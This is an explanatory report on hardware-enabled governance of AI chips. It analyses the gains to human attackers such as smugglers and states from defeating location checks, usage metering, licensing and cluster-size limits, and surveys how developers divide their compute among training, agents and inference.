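# What an attacker gains by defeating different governance functions on AI chips

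## What are the four governance functions, and what does it mean to defeat one?

Hardware-enabled governance is a set of methods, most of them still proposals, for using AI chips to support rules about AI. These chips, called AI accelerators, are designed for the enormous volume of simple arithmetic that neural networks need. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H100, the usual example in the literature. A single accelerator would take too long to train a leading model, so developers use very fast links to join many of them into a cluster. The chips in a cluster share the work of one training run and exchange results as it proceeds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a frontier developer using more than 100,000 H100s.

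This dependence on hardware interests regulators because accelerators are physical objects from a supply chain with very few companies, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy across borders. O'Gara and colleagues also cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them wouldn't affect nearly all other chip buyers.

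The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a control on sales does little once the chip has left the seller. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, exporters and officials have no reliable way to know who holds a chip after export or what the holder does with it. In one case the paper recounts, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Creating a shell company takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while adding it to the official blacklist can take years.

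Rules on training have a similar gap. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps used to measure computation). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' own figures for training compute and have no independent technical way to check them. This has led to interest in chips with part of the rule built in.

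### The four functions

**Location verification** checks where a chip is. A server at a known place sends a challenge, the chip signs an answer, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than the speed of light, *c*, so a reply after *t* seconds means the chip is within *ct*/2 of the server. A reply within 10 milliseconds means it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This helps enforce export controls, because several servers can establish that a chip is not in China without revealing which building it is in.

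**Usage metering** counts the work a chip does and reports the count in a form others can check. It supports thresholds like the European one, and any future agreement that limits the size of training runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how an inspector might use such records. A data centre accounts for what its chips did, the inspector verifies the account, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Because this argument subtracts the chip-hours accounted for from the total available, an undercount anywhere in the records weakens it.

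**Workload licensing** lets a chip run only the amount or kind of work that a signed licence allows. In offline licensing, the most developed design, the chip uses up its licence as it works, and slows or stops when the licence runs out. CNAS lists two targets, smuggled chips and chips whose owners violate an international agreement. The issuer can withhold the next licence from either. Regular renewal would also give owners a reason to install security updates.

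**Cluster-size limits** cap how many chips can exchange data at high speed, typically by sorting them into pods with only slow connections to the outside. Each chip keeps its full speed, but the owner can't use a very large number of them on one model at once. The limit therefore enforces a narrower rule than an outright ban, because buyers whom the exporter does not trust with frontier training could still use the chips for other demanding work.

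### Reporting a breach and preventing one

Location verification and metering only produce information. A chip that reports its location accurately trains models as fast in a forbidden country as in a permitted one, so any consequence has to come from people, such as an official who reads the report, an exporter who cuts off the buyer, or a prosecutor. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's own fleet-monitoring software can likewise show where a GPU is running but cannot disable it.

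Licensing and cluster-size limits act on the machine. Without a valid licence a smuggled accelerator does little or no work, whoever is watching.

Defeating a reporting function, such as a location check, hides a breach. The attacker gains no computing power, because the chips already worked, but may gain more time before anyone responds or keep a supply route open because nobody has traced it. Faking the reports usually works better than cutting them off, since a chip that stops reporting gives an inspector a reason to visit. Defeating a stopping function, such as a licence check, makes the breach possible by turning a useless chip into a useful one.

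The distinction between the two kinds of function depends partly on policy. Ansari describes proposals for "region locking", under which a chip loses functions if nobody can verify its location. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, suggests that a regulator could withhold an operating licence from a user who refuses a legally required check. Under either arrangement, a false report would give an attacker working compute as well as secrecy. O'Gara and colleagues likewise treat knowledge of which chips are connected as a possible basis for either a report or a hard limit. The distinction still holds for each function considered alone, which is where the analysis should start.

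In this report, defeating a function means making the chip or its software misbehave so that the function no longer does its job. For example, it might accept a false location or a false count. This differs from a workaround, such as when a company that cannot import accelerators rents time on them in another country. Better tamper protection does not prevent such workarounds, because every chip involved still behaves as its designers intended.

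### What has to hold for a function to work

Most designs for the four functions rely on a few shared security components. The first is the device key, a secret stored in the chip and used to sign messages that prove the chip's identity. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue for remote location checks, because anyone who extracted it could send convincing answers from somewhere else.

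The second is the root of trust, the small part of a chip on which all its other security checks depend. The H100 has one. Ansari, drawing on work from the research institute RAND, describes keys fused onto the GPU at manufacture, a start-up process that checks the signature on the chip's firmware (its built-in control software), and signed statements about the device's condition that another processor can verify. Each check relies on the earlier ones, so a fault at the root makes all the later checks unreliable.

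Nvidia built these features for cloud customers who share machines with strangers. They protect against a dishonest operator or another customer on the same machine, rather than an owner who can attack the chip in a laboratory. According to the RAND analysis that Ansari quotes, the features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". This matters for governance because the possible attacker owns the chip.

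Two properties describe how well a device is protected against tampering by its owner. Tamper resistance is how much money, skill and time it takes to make a protected device misbehave. Tamper evidence means that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find later. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds tamper responsiveness, which means that the chip reacts to an intrusion by erasing its secrets or destroying itself.

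Tamper resistance is harder to promise than tamper evidence. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking large training runs through logs kept on chips, hardware security specialists generally accept that an attacker with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation and firmware checks. Tamper evidence is more promising, according to the same paper, because most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. But someone has to carry out that inspection, so *Secure, Governable Chips* says only that tamper evidence could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Traces of tampering are worth very little on a chip that has already disappeared into a smuggling network, since no inspector will see them.

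### Who the attackers are

"Adversary" is a technical term in this literature. Aarne, Fist and Withers apply it to anyone who tries to circumvent a mechanism, including an ordinary company trying to evade a regulation. They distinguish minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Presumably, owners in the first make little effort to cheat, owners in the second will cheat if they can avoid discovery, and owners in the third do not care whether they are discovered.

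Ansari sorts attackers by what they can do.

- *Commercial actors* want to escape licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly look for flaws in software and in the logic of the checks, and existing techniques can in principle deal with them.
- *Well-resourced non-state actors* in permissive countries can add selective physical attacks, with equipment that is on the market.
- *States* have specialised laboratories and can take a chip apart. Ansari regards such work as economically implausible across thousands of chips, and worries more about a state that compromises the supply chain, where one hidden flaw could reach a whole production run.

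Ansari's standard is therefore that cheating should cost the first two groups more than compliance, and that cheating by the third should be detectable. The standard is modeled on nuclear inspection, where inspectors do not expect to make cheating physically impossible.

The standard is sensible for a treaty, but it seems to assume that a state fears being caught. The two classifications separately measure an attacker's ability and its need for secrecy, so a more capable attacker can be easier to deter. A government that has signed an agreement and values its reputation is highly capable but has a strong reason to avoid detection, so the risk of leaving evidence of tampering would deter it. A smuggling network may have modest laboratories and no reputation to lose once the chips are out of reach. Only tamper resistance helps against that network, even though it is the weaker attacker on Ansari's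 scale. Any claim that a function is "secure enough" therefore needs to specify both how capable the attacker is and whether discovery would harm it.

### What exists in late 2026

Ansari rates twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means production systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" means the mechanism still needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without working prototypes, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear route to a product. The ratings for the four functions depend a good deal on which version of each is considered.

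| Function | Easier version | Rating | More demanding version | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Software that times a chip's replies | Near-term | Location checks built into hardware, with strong tamper resistance | Requires R&D |
| Usage metering | None rated separately | – | FLOP counting on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Workload licensing | Licence checks built on existing commercial security features | Near-term | Licences and off-switches enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
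| Cluster-size limits | External limits on the size of a cluster | Near-term | Limits built into the chip | Speculative |

These ratings come from a review of work published up to early 2026, not from tests, using the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Even so, it is fairly clear that the versions nearest to use offer the least protection against a determined owner. For metering, for example, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that has to withstand attack.

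Intel has used a similar form of licensing commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. This shows that a manufacturer can gate a chip's abilities, but not that the gate would withstand an attack by a state. Stronger versions exist only on paper. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across a future chip, each independently checking for current authorisation. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, discuss a separate "guarantee processor" on the device that would make verifiable claims about the accelerator's past and future behaviour.

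*Secure, Governable Chips* estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of work to achieve adequate hardware security. Ansari adds four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, bringing the total to between five and a half and eight years.

Location verification has moved furthest. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and the company now requires it of non-US "neoclouds" (specialist providers of AI computing), according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. In the US, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act to the annual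 defence bill, which had not yet passed in early December 2026.

Because of that "or", the law might not lead to location checks on the chip at all, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger's reading of the version that a House committee passed in March. It points out that periodic on-site audits would count as a security mechanism. The parties also disagree about whether location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia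 did not respond to requests for confirmation.

Hardening any of these functions is expensive. A sealed enclosure around an accelerator makes cooling harder and interferes with the fast links that must pass through it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* finds only limited evidence that tamper-proofing succeeds in practice. Ansari expects defences inside the chip to take up area, power and design effort that current proposals do not account for. A designer with a fixed budget cannot give all four functions the best protection available, and an attacker gains something different from defeating each one, so the designer has to decide which function should get the most protection.

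## How can the gain from defeating one function be estimated?

A designer dividing a protection budget needs a way to compare gains as different as a hidden location and a larger training run. Ansari's standard, that cheating should cost a company more than compliance, comes close to providing one but doesn't specify how to measure what the cheater gains. The formulas below are original to this reference. They apply ordinary cost-benefit reasoning to the four functions, and the numbers in the worked examples are invented.

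### Starting from the threat

Lennart Heim, who researches compute governance, argues that one should choose a hardware mechanism by first identifying the threat, then deciding what assurance would reduce concern about it, and only then asking which chip feature could help provide that assurance.

Suppose the threat is that an embargoed military trains a leading model on smuggled accelerators. If officials want to be sure smuggled chips do no useful work, they need licensing. If they only need to learn about a diverted shipment within a month, location verification could be enough. If they can tolerate smuggled chips running as long as nobody can join thousands of them together, a cluster-size limit fits. Someone who started with location verification because it is the closest to ready could easily overlook that knowing where the chips are does not stop the training.

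CNAS similarly recommends that the US Commerce Department work out which security features to require by analysing specific attackers in different export contexts.

Any estimate of the gain from defeating a function has to begin with one attacker, one stock of chips and one goal, because the gain depends on all three. For example, a cloud company that wants to avoid paperwork and a military that wants a hidden data centre would value the same false location report very differently.

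### The value of a set of defeated functions

Let *S* be the set of functions that the attacker has defeated, and let *V*(*S*) be the value to that attacker of the best plan then available. *V*(*S*) subtracts the plan's ordinary expenses, such as electricity, but not the cost of tampering, which is accounted for later. *V*(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, is the value of the attacker's best plan while every function still works.

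The standalone gain of a function *f* is what the attacker gets by defeating *f* and nothing else:

*V*({*f*}) − *V*(∅)

The gain from *f* when all the other functions have already fallen is:

*V*(all) − *V*(all except *f*)

Neither can be negative, because an attacker who defeats one more function can always use the old plan. But they can differ greatly, as two pairs of functions show.

| Pair of functions | *V* with neither defeated | *V* with only the licence check defeated | *V* with only the other function defeated | *V* with both defeated |
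|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence check and cluster-size limit | 10 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Licence check and location check | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For example, a smuggler might hold chips that a licence check stops from running and a cluster-size limit restricts to small pods. While both functions hold, the smuggler rents a little computing abroad, which is worth 10. Defeating only the licence check lets the chips run in small pods, which is worth 30. Defeating only the cluster-size limit leaves the value at 10, because the chips still don't run. Defeating both makes a large training run possible, which is worth 100.

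The standalone gain from defeating the licence check is therefore 20, but the gain rises to 90 if the cluster-size limit has already been defeated. Defeating the cluster-size limit gains the smuggler 0 on its own and 70 if the licence check has already been defeated. Defeating both gains 90. Adding the standalone gains greatly underestimates this total, at 20, and adding the gains that assume the other function has already been defeated greatly overestimates it, at 160.

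Adding the standalone gains for the licence check and the location check overstates the gain from defeating both. If the issuer renews licences only for chips that report a permitted location, an attacker who fakes the location receives genuine licences, and an attacker who defeats the licence check doesn't need any. Each function has a standalone gain of 90, but defeating the second adds nothing, so the total gain is 90 rather than 180.

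A smuggler who wants the large training run must pay to defeat both the licence check and the cluster-size limit, so the designer can mostly strengthen whichever is cheaper to strengthen. The licence check still needs enough protection to cover the gain of 20 from defeating it alone. But an attacker who can either fake a location or defeat a licence check will choose the cheaper attack, so strengthening only one function achieves very little once the other is cheaper to attack.

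The Shapley value, a standard way to split a joint gain in game theory, averages each function's contribution over every order in which an attacker could defeat the functions. For the licence check and the cluster-size limit it gives 55 and 35, which add up to the joint gain of 90. But attackers don't defeat functions in a random order, so these averages are not much help in deciding what to protect. Comparing sets of defeated functions is more useful. Four functions give sixteen possible sets, and the attacker will pick the set for which *V*(*S*) − *V*(∅) exceeds the cost of tampering by the most.

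### Workarounds set the baseline

*V*(∅) is rarely zero. It covers everything the attacker can do without tampering, which includes obeying the rule, giving up, and using a workaround.

One workaround is to obtain chips that have no lock. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell export-controlled H100s. A buyer who can get those has less reason to break the licence check on a later chip, and would pay no more for the attack than for the same computing on unlocked hardware. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without governance mechanisms will keep growing while the mechanisms are delayed. Delay therefore raises *V*(∅) and lowers the gain from tampering, but only because attackers can get more computing without it.

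Other workarounds use governed chips as their designers intended. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists task splitting as a remaining risk even for tamper-proof caps on FLOP. Ansari illustrates this with an example from a RAND model. Training BLOOM, an openly released language model, took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. In theory, a developer could have presented that work as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each, and every meter reading would still have been accurate.

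A function can protect something valuable even if an attacker would gain little by defeating it. For example, a cluster-size limit might block a training run worth 1,000 to an attacker. If the attacker can split the work across pods with slow connections and still get a result worth 950, defeating the limit gains only 50. The gain rises to 900 if the split run gives a result worth only 100. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, but that it is unclear how far such methods can keep up with the frontier. So how much tamper resistance a cluster-size limit needs depends partly on progress in training methods, which hardware engineers do not control.

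Regulators can also change the baseline. If they stop embargoed customers from renting computing abroad, *V*(∅) falls and the gain from tampering rises by the same amount. A licence check that was strong enough while rental was easy may then be too weak, even though nobody has found a new attack.

### What an attack costs

The expected cost of an attack has three parts:

*F* + *nc* + *pP*

*F* is the fixed cost of developing the attack, *n* is the number of devices the attacker has to compromise, and *c* is the cost per device. The last term is the expected penalty, where *p* is the chance of being caught and *P* is the damage to the attacker if caught.

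Experts' pay is probably a small part of *F*. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021), a paper on smart-card chips, puts the average salary of a professional expert at around 45,000 euros a year. Employing ten experts for a year would therefore cost 450,000 euros, not counting equipment and ruined chips. According to the same paper, a chip may withstand very expensive attacks of one kind but fall to a cheap attack of another. *F* and *c* must therefore describe the cheapest attack that works rather than the one the designer had in mind.

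Write *G* for the gain. Tampering pays when *G* is greater than *F* + *nc* + *pP*. Setting the two sides equal and solving for *c* gives the break-even cost per device:

*c*\* = (*G* − *F* − *pP*) / *n*

If the real cost per device is above *c*\*, the attack loses money. Suppose the gain is $90 million, the attack costs $10 million to develop, and the expected penalty is $20 million. That leaves $60 million to spend on the devices. The break-even cost is then $60,000 per device if the attacker has to compromise 1,000 devices, or $6 million per device if ten are enough.

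The number of devices an attacker must compromise depends on the function. A licence check stops each chip separately, so the attacker normally has to unlock every chip it wants to use. For cluster-size limits, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a few compromised devices could link clusters that are supposed to be separate, at a much lower total cost than compromising every device. If so, for the same gain, each device that enforces a cluster-size limit could need about a hundred times the protection of a device that enforces a licence.

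Compromising fewer devices also makes discovery less likely. If an attacker tampers with all 1,000 chips in a data centre, an inspector who can recognise tampering needs to open only one. If the attacker tampers with ten, the inspector has about an 18% chance of finding any of them by opening 20 chips at random. The lower chance of discovery reduces the expected penalty and raises the break-even cost further.

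The size of the operation matters too. Where each extra chip brings the same gain *g*, the total gain is *ng* and the formula becomes:

*c*\* = *g* − (*F* + *pP*) / *n*

If each chip brings in $90,000 and the development cost and expected penalty still total $30 million, the break-even cost per chip is again $60,000 with 1,000 chips. With 10,000 chips it rises to $87,000, because the fixed cost is spread over more chips. With 100 it is negative, so the attack would lose money even if compromising each chip cost nothing. A high development cost therefore keeps out small smugglers who would have to develop the attack themselves, but it does little against a large network or a small smuggler who can buy a finished attack.

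In a class break, an attack works on every chip of a type once someone has developed it. The cost per device is then close to zero, and only *F* and the expected penalty deter the attacker. Poor design can cause the same problem without any advanced attack. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) notes that if chips have no device ID, or one that is easy to change, a single licence could serve thousands of chips. Device keys shared between chips would be a similar weakness. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes thousands of separate checks on each chip, which should raise *c* because getting past one check would no longer be enough.

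The formula represents deterrence as the expected penalty, *pP*, which depends on how much the attacker minds being caught. An openly adversarial attacker is indifferent to discovery, so its expected penalty is zero. In the example with 1,000 chips, this raises the break-even cost from $60,000 to $80,000 per chip, and tamper resistance has to supply the $20,000 that deterrence no longer provides.

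Ansari's comparison with the cost of compliance is a special case of this scheme. If a company can get the same computing legally by paying for a licence, *V*(∅) already includes that option, and the company can gain no more from tampering than the fee and trouble it avoids. A smuggler whom no issuer would license has no compliant option, so the break-even cost depends on what the computing is worth.

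### Time to detection limits the gain from a false report

Since defeating a reporting function gives the attacker time and not computing power, the gain depends on how long the deception lasts. Let the forbidden activity be worth *v* per month. Officials would stop it after *t*<sub>0</sub> months if the reports were true, and after *t*<sub>1</sub> months if they were false. The gain from faking the reports is:

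*v*(*t*<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sub>0</sub>)

If an activity is worth $2 million a month to an attacker, a false report that delays the response from month 3 to month 15 gains the attacker $24 million. If a yearly inspection would reveal the deception by month 12, the gain is at most $18 million. Inspections can therefore reduce the value of an attack without making the chip harder to tamper with.

Both times must include the response as well as the discovery. Adding a shell company to the official blacklist can take years, and such delays make false reports less valuable. If officials need two years to act on a true report and the attacker needs the chips for only 15 months, faking the report gains nothing on those chips, though it may still protect the supply route for the next shipment. Quicker enforcement would make location verification more effective and give attackers more reason to defeat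 it.

Training runs complicate the formula because most of their value arrives at the end. If officials stop a four-month run in month 3, the attacker may have little to show for it, but if they come in month 5, the model is finished. A false report therefore matters only if a true one would have led officials to stop the run in time. Yearly inspections could easily miss the whole run, so they would work through the expected penalty, which does not deter an attacker who is indifferent to discovery. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident chips may be secure enough where occasional inspections are possible. This is more convincing for activities that build up value slowly, such as selling computing time, than for a run that can finish between two inspections.

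The gain from defeating a licence check can also end early if officials find and seize the unlocked chip. But if the chip has disappeared into a smuggling network, the gain lasts for as long as the chip is worth running.

### Can strategic value be priced?

All of these formulas require a number for *V*, which may not exist. A company can price a month of computing because it can rent one. A government that wants a model for intelligence work or weapons design usually can't sell the result, doesn't know beforehand how good the model will be, and may care mainly about getting there before a rival. O'Gara and colleagues write that covert evasion could bring "significant economic or military advantages", but nobody has a reliable way to convert the military advantages into dollars.

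Ranking functions by what an attacker gains from defeating them may need only order-of-magnitude estimates. Judgements about chip security already rely on similarly rough figures. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* accepts that no hardware resists every kind of attack, and treats a chip as extremely secure if the only attack that works costs hundreds of millions of euros. That judgement would be the same whether the attack cost 200 million or 400 million. Likewise, if defeating one function gains an attacker about $1 billion and defeating another gains about $10 million, both estimates could be wrong by a factor of three without changing the order.

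Budgets help estimate the gain's order of magnitude. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues estimated that each frontier developer was spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A government willing to spend that much on a comparable project would presumably spend tens of millions more on the tampering that makes it possible.

An analyst can sometimes compare two functions without knowing the value of what they protect. If a licence check and a cluster-size limit both block the same training run, the value at stake is the same for both. When the fixed costs and penalties are small next to that value, the ratio between the two break-even costs depends only on how many devices each attack requires. The analyst can then tell which function needs more protection per device, whether the run is worth $100 million or $10 billion.

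The reply is much weaker where a workaround is nearly as good as tampering. The gain is the difference between their values, so when those values are close, small errors in estimating them can be larger than the gain itself. In the earlier example, tampering with the cluster-size limit gave a run worth 1,000 and the workaround gave one worth 950. If each estimate could be wrong by 10%, the gain of 50 could be anything from zero to 245. Order-of-magnitude estimates are too rough for such a case, and it would be better to measure how well the workaround performs.

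They also don't settle comparisons between functions that restrict different activities, such as smuggling and a single large training run, unless someone first decides how much each activity matters. That decision also has to consider people other than the attacker. *V* measures what the attacker would pay, which helps predict whether an attack will happen, but a group with little money might place a low dollar value on a stolen week of computing and still do enormous harm with it.

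## Which uses of AI chips are strategically most valuable, and which function stands in their way?

How much an attack matters depends on what the attacker uses the chips for. Two of the main uses create or improve a model. The first is pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The second is reinforcement learning, which comes later and rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. It is often done alongside synthetic data generation, where models write training material for other models.

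The other main uses involve inference, which means running a trained model. They are AI research by agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), commercial services such as chatbots, and military, cyber or surveillance work.

### How developers divide their compute

Final training runs take up a small part of developers' computing budgets, although training runs dominate policy debates. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their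 spending when they listed on the stock market.

These shares are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one model family, and falls to about 12% without it. All the shares are of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers (inference) in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. If final training runs still took about a tenth of R&D compute, they used only around 5% of OpenAI's total.

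An attacker might divide its chips differently from a leading developer. Leading developers spend heavily on finding out what works, and Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns from them could reproduce the results for a fraction of the cost. The final run would then take up a larger share of the competitor's budget. The evidence for this is weak, since MiniMax's figures fit the prediction but Z.ai's do not. Still, an attacker may need fewer chips than the developer it is trying to catch.

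### What each use requires

The chip counts below are order-of-magnitude estimates in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

| Use | Chips | Duration | Fast links needed | Need for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a frontier model | 100,000 or more | A few months | Across the whole cluster | High if a rule forbids the run |
| Reinforcement learning and synthetic data | Up to hundreds of thousands | Weeks to months | Among the chips that update the model | High for a forbidden model, lower for data alone |
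| Agents for AI research | 30,000 to 300,000 for 30,000 agents, plus their experiments | Continuous | Within each copy of the model | Mostly from competitors, unless a rule limits such research |
| Commercial services | About 870,000 at OpenAI, far fewer at a small provider | Continuous | Within each copy of the model | Low, because customers have to find the service |
| Military, cyber or surveillance work | Thousands for a cyber operation, tens of thousands or more for mass surveillance | Days to years | Within each copy of the model | High for military and cyber work, often low for surveillance at home |

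For **pre-training**, the figure of 100,000 H100s comes from O'Gara and colleagues' example of a frontier developer. If those chips ran at 35% of their top speed, near the upper end of what Denain and Wu assume, they would perform about 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days and pass the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in less than four days. Leading developers can now go well beyond this scale. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. Using 5% of OpenAI's fleet over a year means using about 87,000 chips on average, so a run that did the same amount of computing in a few months could use several hundred thousand.

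Pre-training needs fast links between chips because the chips repeatedly combine their updates to the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, produces about two terabytes of updates at every step, while a thousand-word answer from the same model is only a few kilobytes. A limit on communication can therefore obstruct training without obstructing inference.

**Reinforcement learning** falls between the two. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach only 5–20% of their top speed during this work, compared with 15–35% in pre-training, so the same number of operations takes perhaps two or three times as many chip-hours.

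The chips making the attempts don't need fast links to each other, but they need updated copies of the model as it improves. Sending a two-terabyte copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes, which is workable if a group of chips can run for hours between copies but not if it needs a new one every few seconds. Generating synthetic data is easier still, because separate sites can produce it in batches and send only the text.

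These later stages can matter as much as pre-training. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, training data that OpenAI released in November 2026 showed little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the progress between them came from later stages. However, pre-training has improved again since GPT-5.3, and measurement problems may affect the comparison.

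The best public figure for **agents doing AI research** comes from Anthropic. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If that number holds around the clock, that is about 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates compute.

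This workforce would occupy about 2.5% of the capacity Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025 if each agent used one H100-equivalent, and about 25% if each used ten. OpenAI's figures suggest that the true number of chips per agent lies in this range. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, $600 would rent 8 to 17 chips for a full day. The number per agent is probably lower, because customer prices presumably include a profit margin and one researcher often runs several agents.

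The agents also need chips for their experiments, which could take far more than running the agents themselves. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier projection of how a leading developer would use its compute in 2027, allocated 5–10% to running AI researchers, 35% to their experiments, and 20% to synthetic data. In a fleet the size of OpenAI's, that 20% would be about 350,000 chips. So a smuggler with a few thousand chips could run plenty of agents but might not have enough chips to test their ideas at scale.

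**Commercial services** use the most chips, and their operators have the least reason to hide what they are doing. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, serves around a billion people. An attacker gains revenue, which can then pay for research.

Governments do not publish chip counts for **military, cyber or surveillance work**, so they have to be estimated from other uses. A cyber operation with 1,000 agents would need 1,000 to 10,000 chips, at the same one to ten per agent. The number of chips needed for surveillance grows with the number of people watched. OpenAI has roughly one chip for every 1,150 users, so a government that spent as much computing on each of 100 million residents would need about 87,000. Sorting text messages would take far fewer, and analysing video might take more. Even 87,000 chips is small next to a leading developer's fleet.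 Yet O'Gara and colleagues say the US and allied export controls are meant to limit military and surveillance use, which can need fewer chips than most other uses.

### Is training or inference the bigger prize?

One argument for guarding training is that people can copy a finished model. Its weights (the numbers that training produces) are a file that can be used in any country with enough chips to run the model, so preventing one training run prevents every later use. Regulators would also have only a handful of frontier organisations to watch, which is why O'Gara and colleagues want hardware mechanisms aimed at them. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors would probably still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but argue that a regime could still govern the most powerful models, which they consider the most likely source of international security risks.

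But if models are easy to copy, an attacker may not need to train one. It can steal the weights, download an openly released model, or train on the answers of a rival's model. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on Claude's answers and says the company extracted over 13 million exchanges. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the gap between open models and the best closed ones at four months. If a model four months behind the best closed ones is good enough for the attacker, its limit is the number of copies it can run.

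The strongest evidence that running more copies brings a strategic advantage comes from AI research. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means it could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. At OpenAI, agents worked less in total than humans before June. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

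METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data to see how this affects the pace of development. It concluded that the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Thirty thousand agents that speed up work on the next model are strategically valuable even when no frontier training run is under way.

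This evidence does not show that the developer with the most agents wins. OpenAI reports that over half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention, and it expects research as a whole to speed up less than its counts of code and experiments suggest. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that it is hard to tell by how much. He also cites METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check these claims. There is even less public evidence about military advantage, where the argument is mostly that more copies of a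 capable model can search for more weaknesses or read more intercepted messages.

Which view is right depends on what the attacker already has. A government that has no strong model, and can't steal or download one, gains most from a training run. A government that already has one, or is content to stay four months behind, gains more from extra chips for inference and experiments. The second situation seems increasingly common, as long as developers keep releasing capable models openly. Whoever trains frontier models still gets new capabilities first, and four months could matter a great deal if each model helps to build the next.

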